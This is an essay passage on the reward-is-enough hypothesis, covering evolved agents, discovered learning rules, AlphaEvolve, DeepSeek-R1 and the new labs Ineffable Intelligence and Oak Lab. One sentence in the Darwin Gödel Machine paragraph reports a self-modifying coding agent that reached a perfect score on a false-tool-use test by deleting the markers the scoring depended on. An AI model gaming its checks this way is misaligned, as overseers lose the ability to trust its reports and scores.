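The researchers also ran evolution in three worlds: flat ground, hilly ground, and hilly ground on which the animal had to push a box to a target. They then taught the winning bodies eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope and escaping from a hilly pit. Bodies from the hardest world generally learned these tasks best. Silver and colleagues claim that richer environments demand more ability, which predicts this result. Here the researchers deliberately varied the environment and kept the search method the same.

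The abilities were all forms of moving and pushing. The designers fixed every animal's type of neural network and learning algorithm, so evolution could not improve the brain. The search was still small, since 4,000 animals is fewer than the number of nematodes in a handful of good soil.

### Searching for a learning rule

Evolution also produced the rules by which brains learn, whereas most reinforcement-learning researchers still write their agents' learning rules by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind used a search to find learning rules instead. The team included Singh and Silver, who had co-written *Reward is enough*.

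In their system, a second neural network replaces the hand-written rule. It receives a record of an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and it outputs the policy and predictions that the agent should move towards. Many agents learn by this rule in different games, and the outer loop then adjusts the second network so that such agents earn more reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the search could find useful things to predict. Some of these predictions came to anticipate important events, such as large rewards.

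The rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat every published rule on those games, including that of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. Another rule, discovered using 103 environments, did even better on several other tests. So a search guided only by reward can find a learning algorithm better than the ones experts designed, which removes one reason to think that engineers must always supply the algorithm.

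The search for the Atari rule also used little computation. It took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores, or at most about 10²² operations, ten billion billion times fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Much of the reduction came from using gradients instead of random mutation in the outer loop. The designers also supplied the agents' networks, the general form of the rule and dozens of games with frequent scores. The search replaced perhaps a few decades of research on learning rules, not the half a billion years of evolution that produced brains.

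### Language models that propose the variations

Most random mutations that have any effect are harmful. Since 2023, several groups have replaced random mutation with a language model that reads a program and suggests an improvement. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores programs. The system repeatedly picks some of the better programs found so far, prompts Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to them, and scores the results.

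AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. The results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and kept asking for improvements to the original program, and also when they used a weaker language model.

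The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. Its score on a test of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although its underlying language model did not change. In one experiment, the researchers scored it on how rarely it falsely reported using a tool, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring depended on. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains the language model itself, by reinforcement learning, while the model works on a single problem.

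Tierra and Avida relied almost entirely on selection to separate good changes from bad ones. In AlphaEvolve, much of this sorting happens before selection, because Gemini has learned from a vast amount of human code and mathematics which changes are likely to help. Another system of this kind, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025), set a record for packing circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs, whereas evolving one logic function in an Avida population took millions of genomes. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are good evidence that variation and selection are useful to engineers, but they can't show that these would be enough without the human knowledge in the language models.

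### How companies made the strongest systems of 2026

Unlike the agents in XLand and Avida, the strongest general systems of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models, began as networks pretrained to predict human text. Their makers then improved them by reinforcement learning, usually after teaching them to imitate examples of good answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear account of the last stage. The company took a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, skipped the usual training on examples of good answers, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and correct formatting. Its score on the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model began to write much longer solutions, check its work and go back when something looked wrong, although none of these habits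 was directly rewarded.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis would predict this result, except that the reinforcement learning started from a pretrained model. The pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, compared with about 100,000 for the reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on a smaller pretrained model, it reached only 47%. The same small model reached about 73% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions written by the large one. Companies have since spent a much larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning, but they still begin with human text.

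Reward is not necessary for much of what people call intelligence. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs after learning only to predict text. Calling accurate prediction a kind of reward would stretch the word, because a model that predicts text never has to explore. The small DeepSeek model also shows that a network can learn by imitation what another network learned from reward. But the first network still had to be trained with reward, which is the main method that has worked for abilities beyond those in the human text.

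Whether reward is sufficient remains open, partly because nobody has tried it on the same scale. The hide-and-seek agents had 1.6 million parameters. At the usual six operations per parameter for each step of training, 31.7 billion steps come to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even if the true figure was a thousand times higher, GPT-6 Astra's training would still have used about three million times as much. These agents' failure to become generally intelligent is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a language model trained with so little computation would not be very impressive either.

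The evidence on efficiency is much less favourable to training by reward alone. Agents with no prior training needed tens of millions of games to discover that a box can block a doorway, which a pretrained model can explain before it receives any reward. Companies had a strong commercial reason to avoid the expense of collecting and cleaning trillions of words, but none of the leading ones found a way to do so.

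### Two companies that want to do without human data

Silver thinks the human text will eventually become a limitation. In their 2025 paper, he and Sutton imagined an agent that had learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago, and suggested it might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. To do better, it would have to make predictions, test them and discard the ones that failed. Fortune (2026) called Silver one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, since he had often argued that no other method could take machines beyond human knowledge.

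His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the most direct test of that view so far. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In September it announced six cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of those three, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on the discovered learning rule and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google Cloud will supply the computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

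EQT Ventures, one of Ineffable's investors, writes that "Darwin gave us a law for life" and hopes that Ineffable will find a matching law that explains intelligence and can be used to build it. Natural selection explains how life adapts but not how to build an organism, so a law that did both for intelligence would be more useful to an engineer.

The investors' best evidence comes from Go. Huang and Lin point out that when DeepMind trained its program through self-play alone, without human games, its Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800. Human data had apparently become unnecessary, and perhaps a handicap. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and self-play always provides an opponent at the right level. AlphaStar, which played the messier game StarCraft II, still began by imitating people.

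Ineffable will have to provide an equivalent, for ordinary life, of the rules and the opponent in Go. Huang and Lin write that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which leaves open how much its builders will put into that world. If they fill it with graded lessons, the agent will get human knowledge from the curriculum instead of from text. An agent that developed its own language in a world without human language or lessons in communication would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than another superhuman game player.

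In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) both report that the lab wants to build an agent that runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The lab is named after an architecture called Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that extends over time, such as walking to the door. The agent learns a model of what each option leads to and uses it to plan.

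Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, gives the target as a trillion parameters that learn and plan in real time. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a chip with the same efficiency could do about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second on 20 watts. Learning from one observation takes about six operations per parameter, which would allow roughly five updates a second. 20 watts could therefore conceivably cover the computation, but moving a trillion parameters in and out of memory five times a second would take far more power on present hardware.

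Oak Lab and Ineffable disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the Oak Lab founders' "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and it has to keep learning for as long as it operates. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". A simulated world can run thousands of times faster than the real one, and in as many copies as Ineffable can pay for. This gives Ineffable a great advantage if Sutton and Javed are wrong, but if they are right, an agent trained in a simulator will eventually run out of things to learn from it, as the hiders and seekers did.

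By early December 2026 Ineffable had published no results, and Oak Lab was less than five months old.
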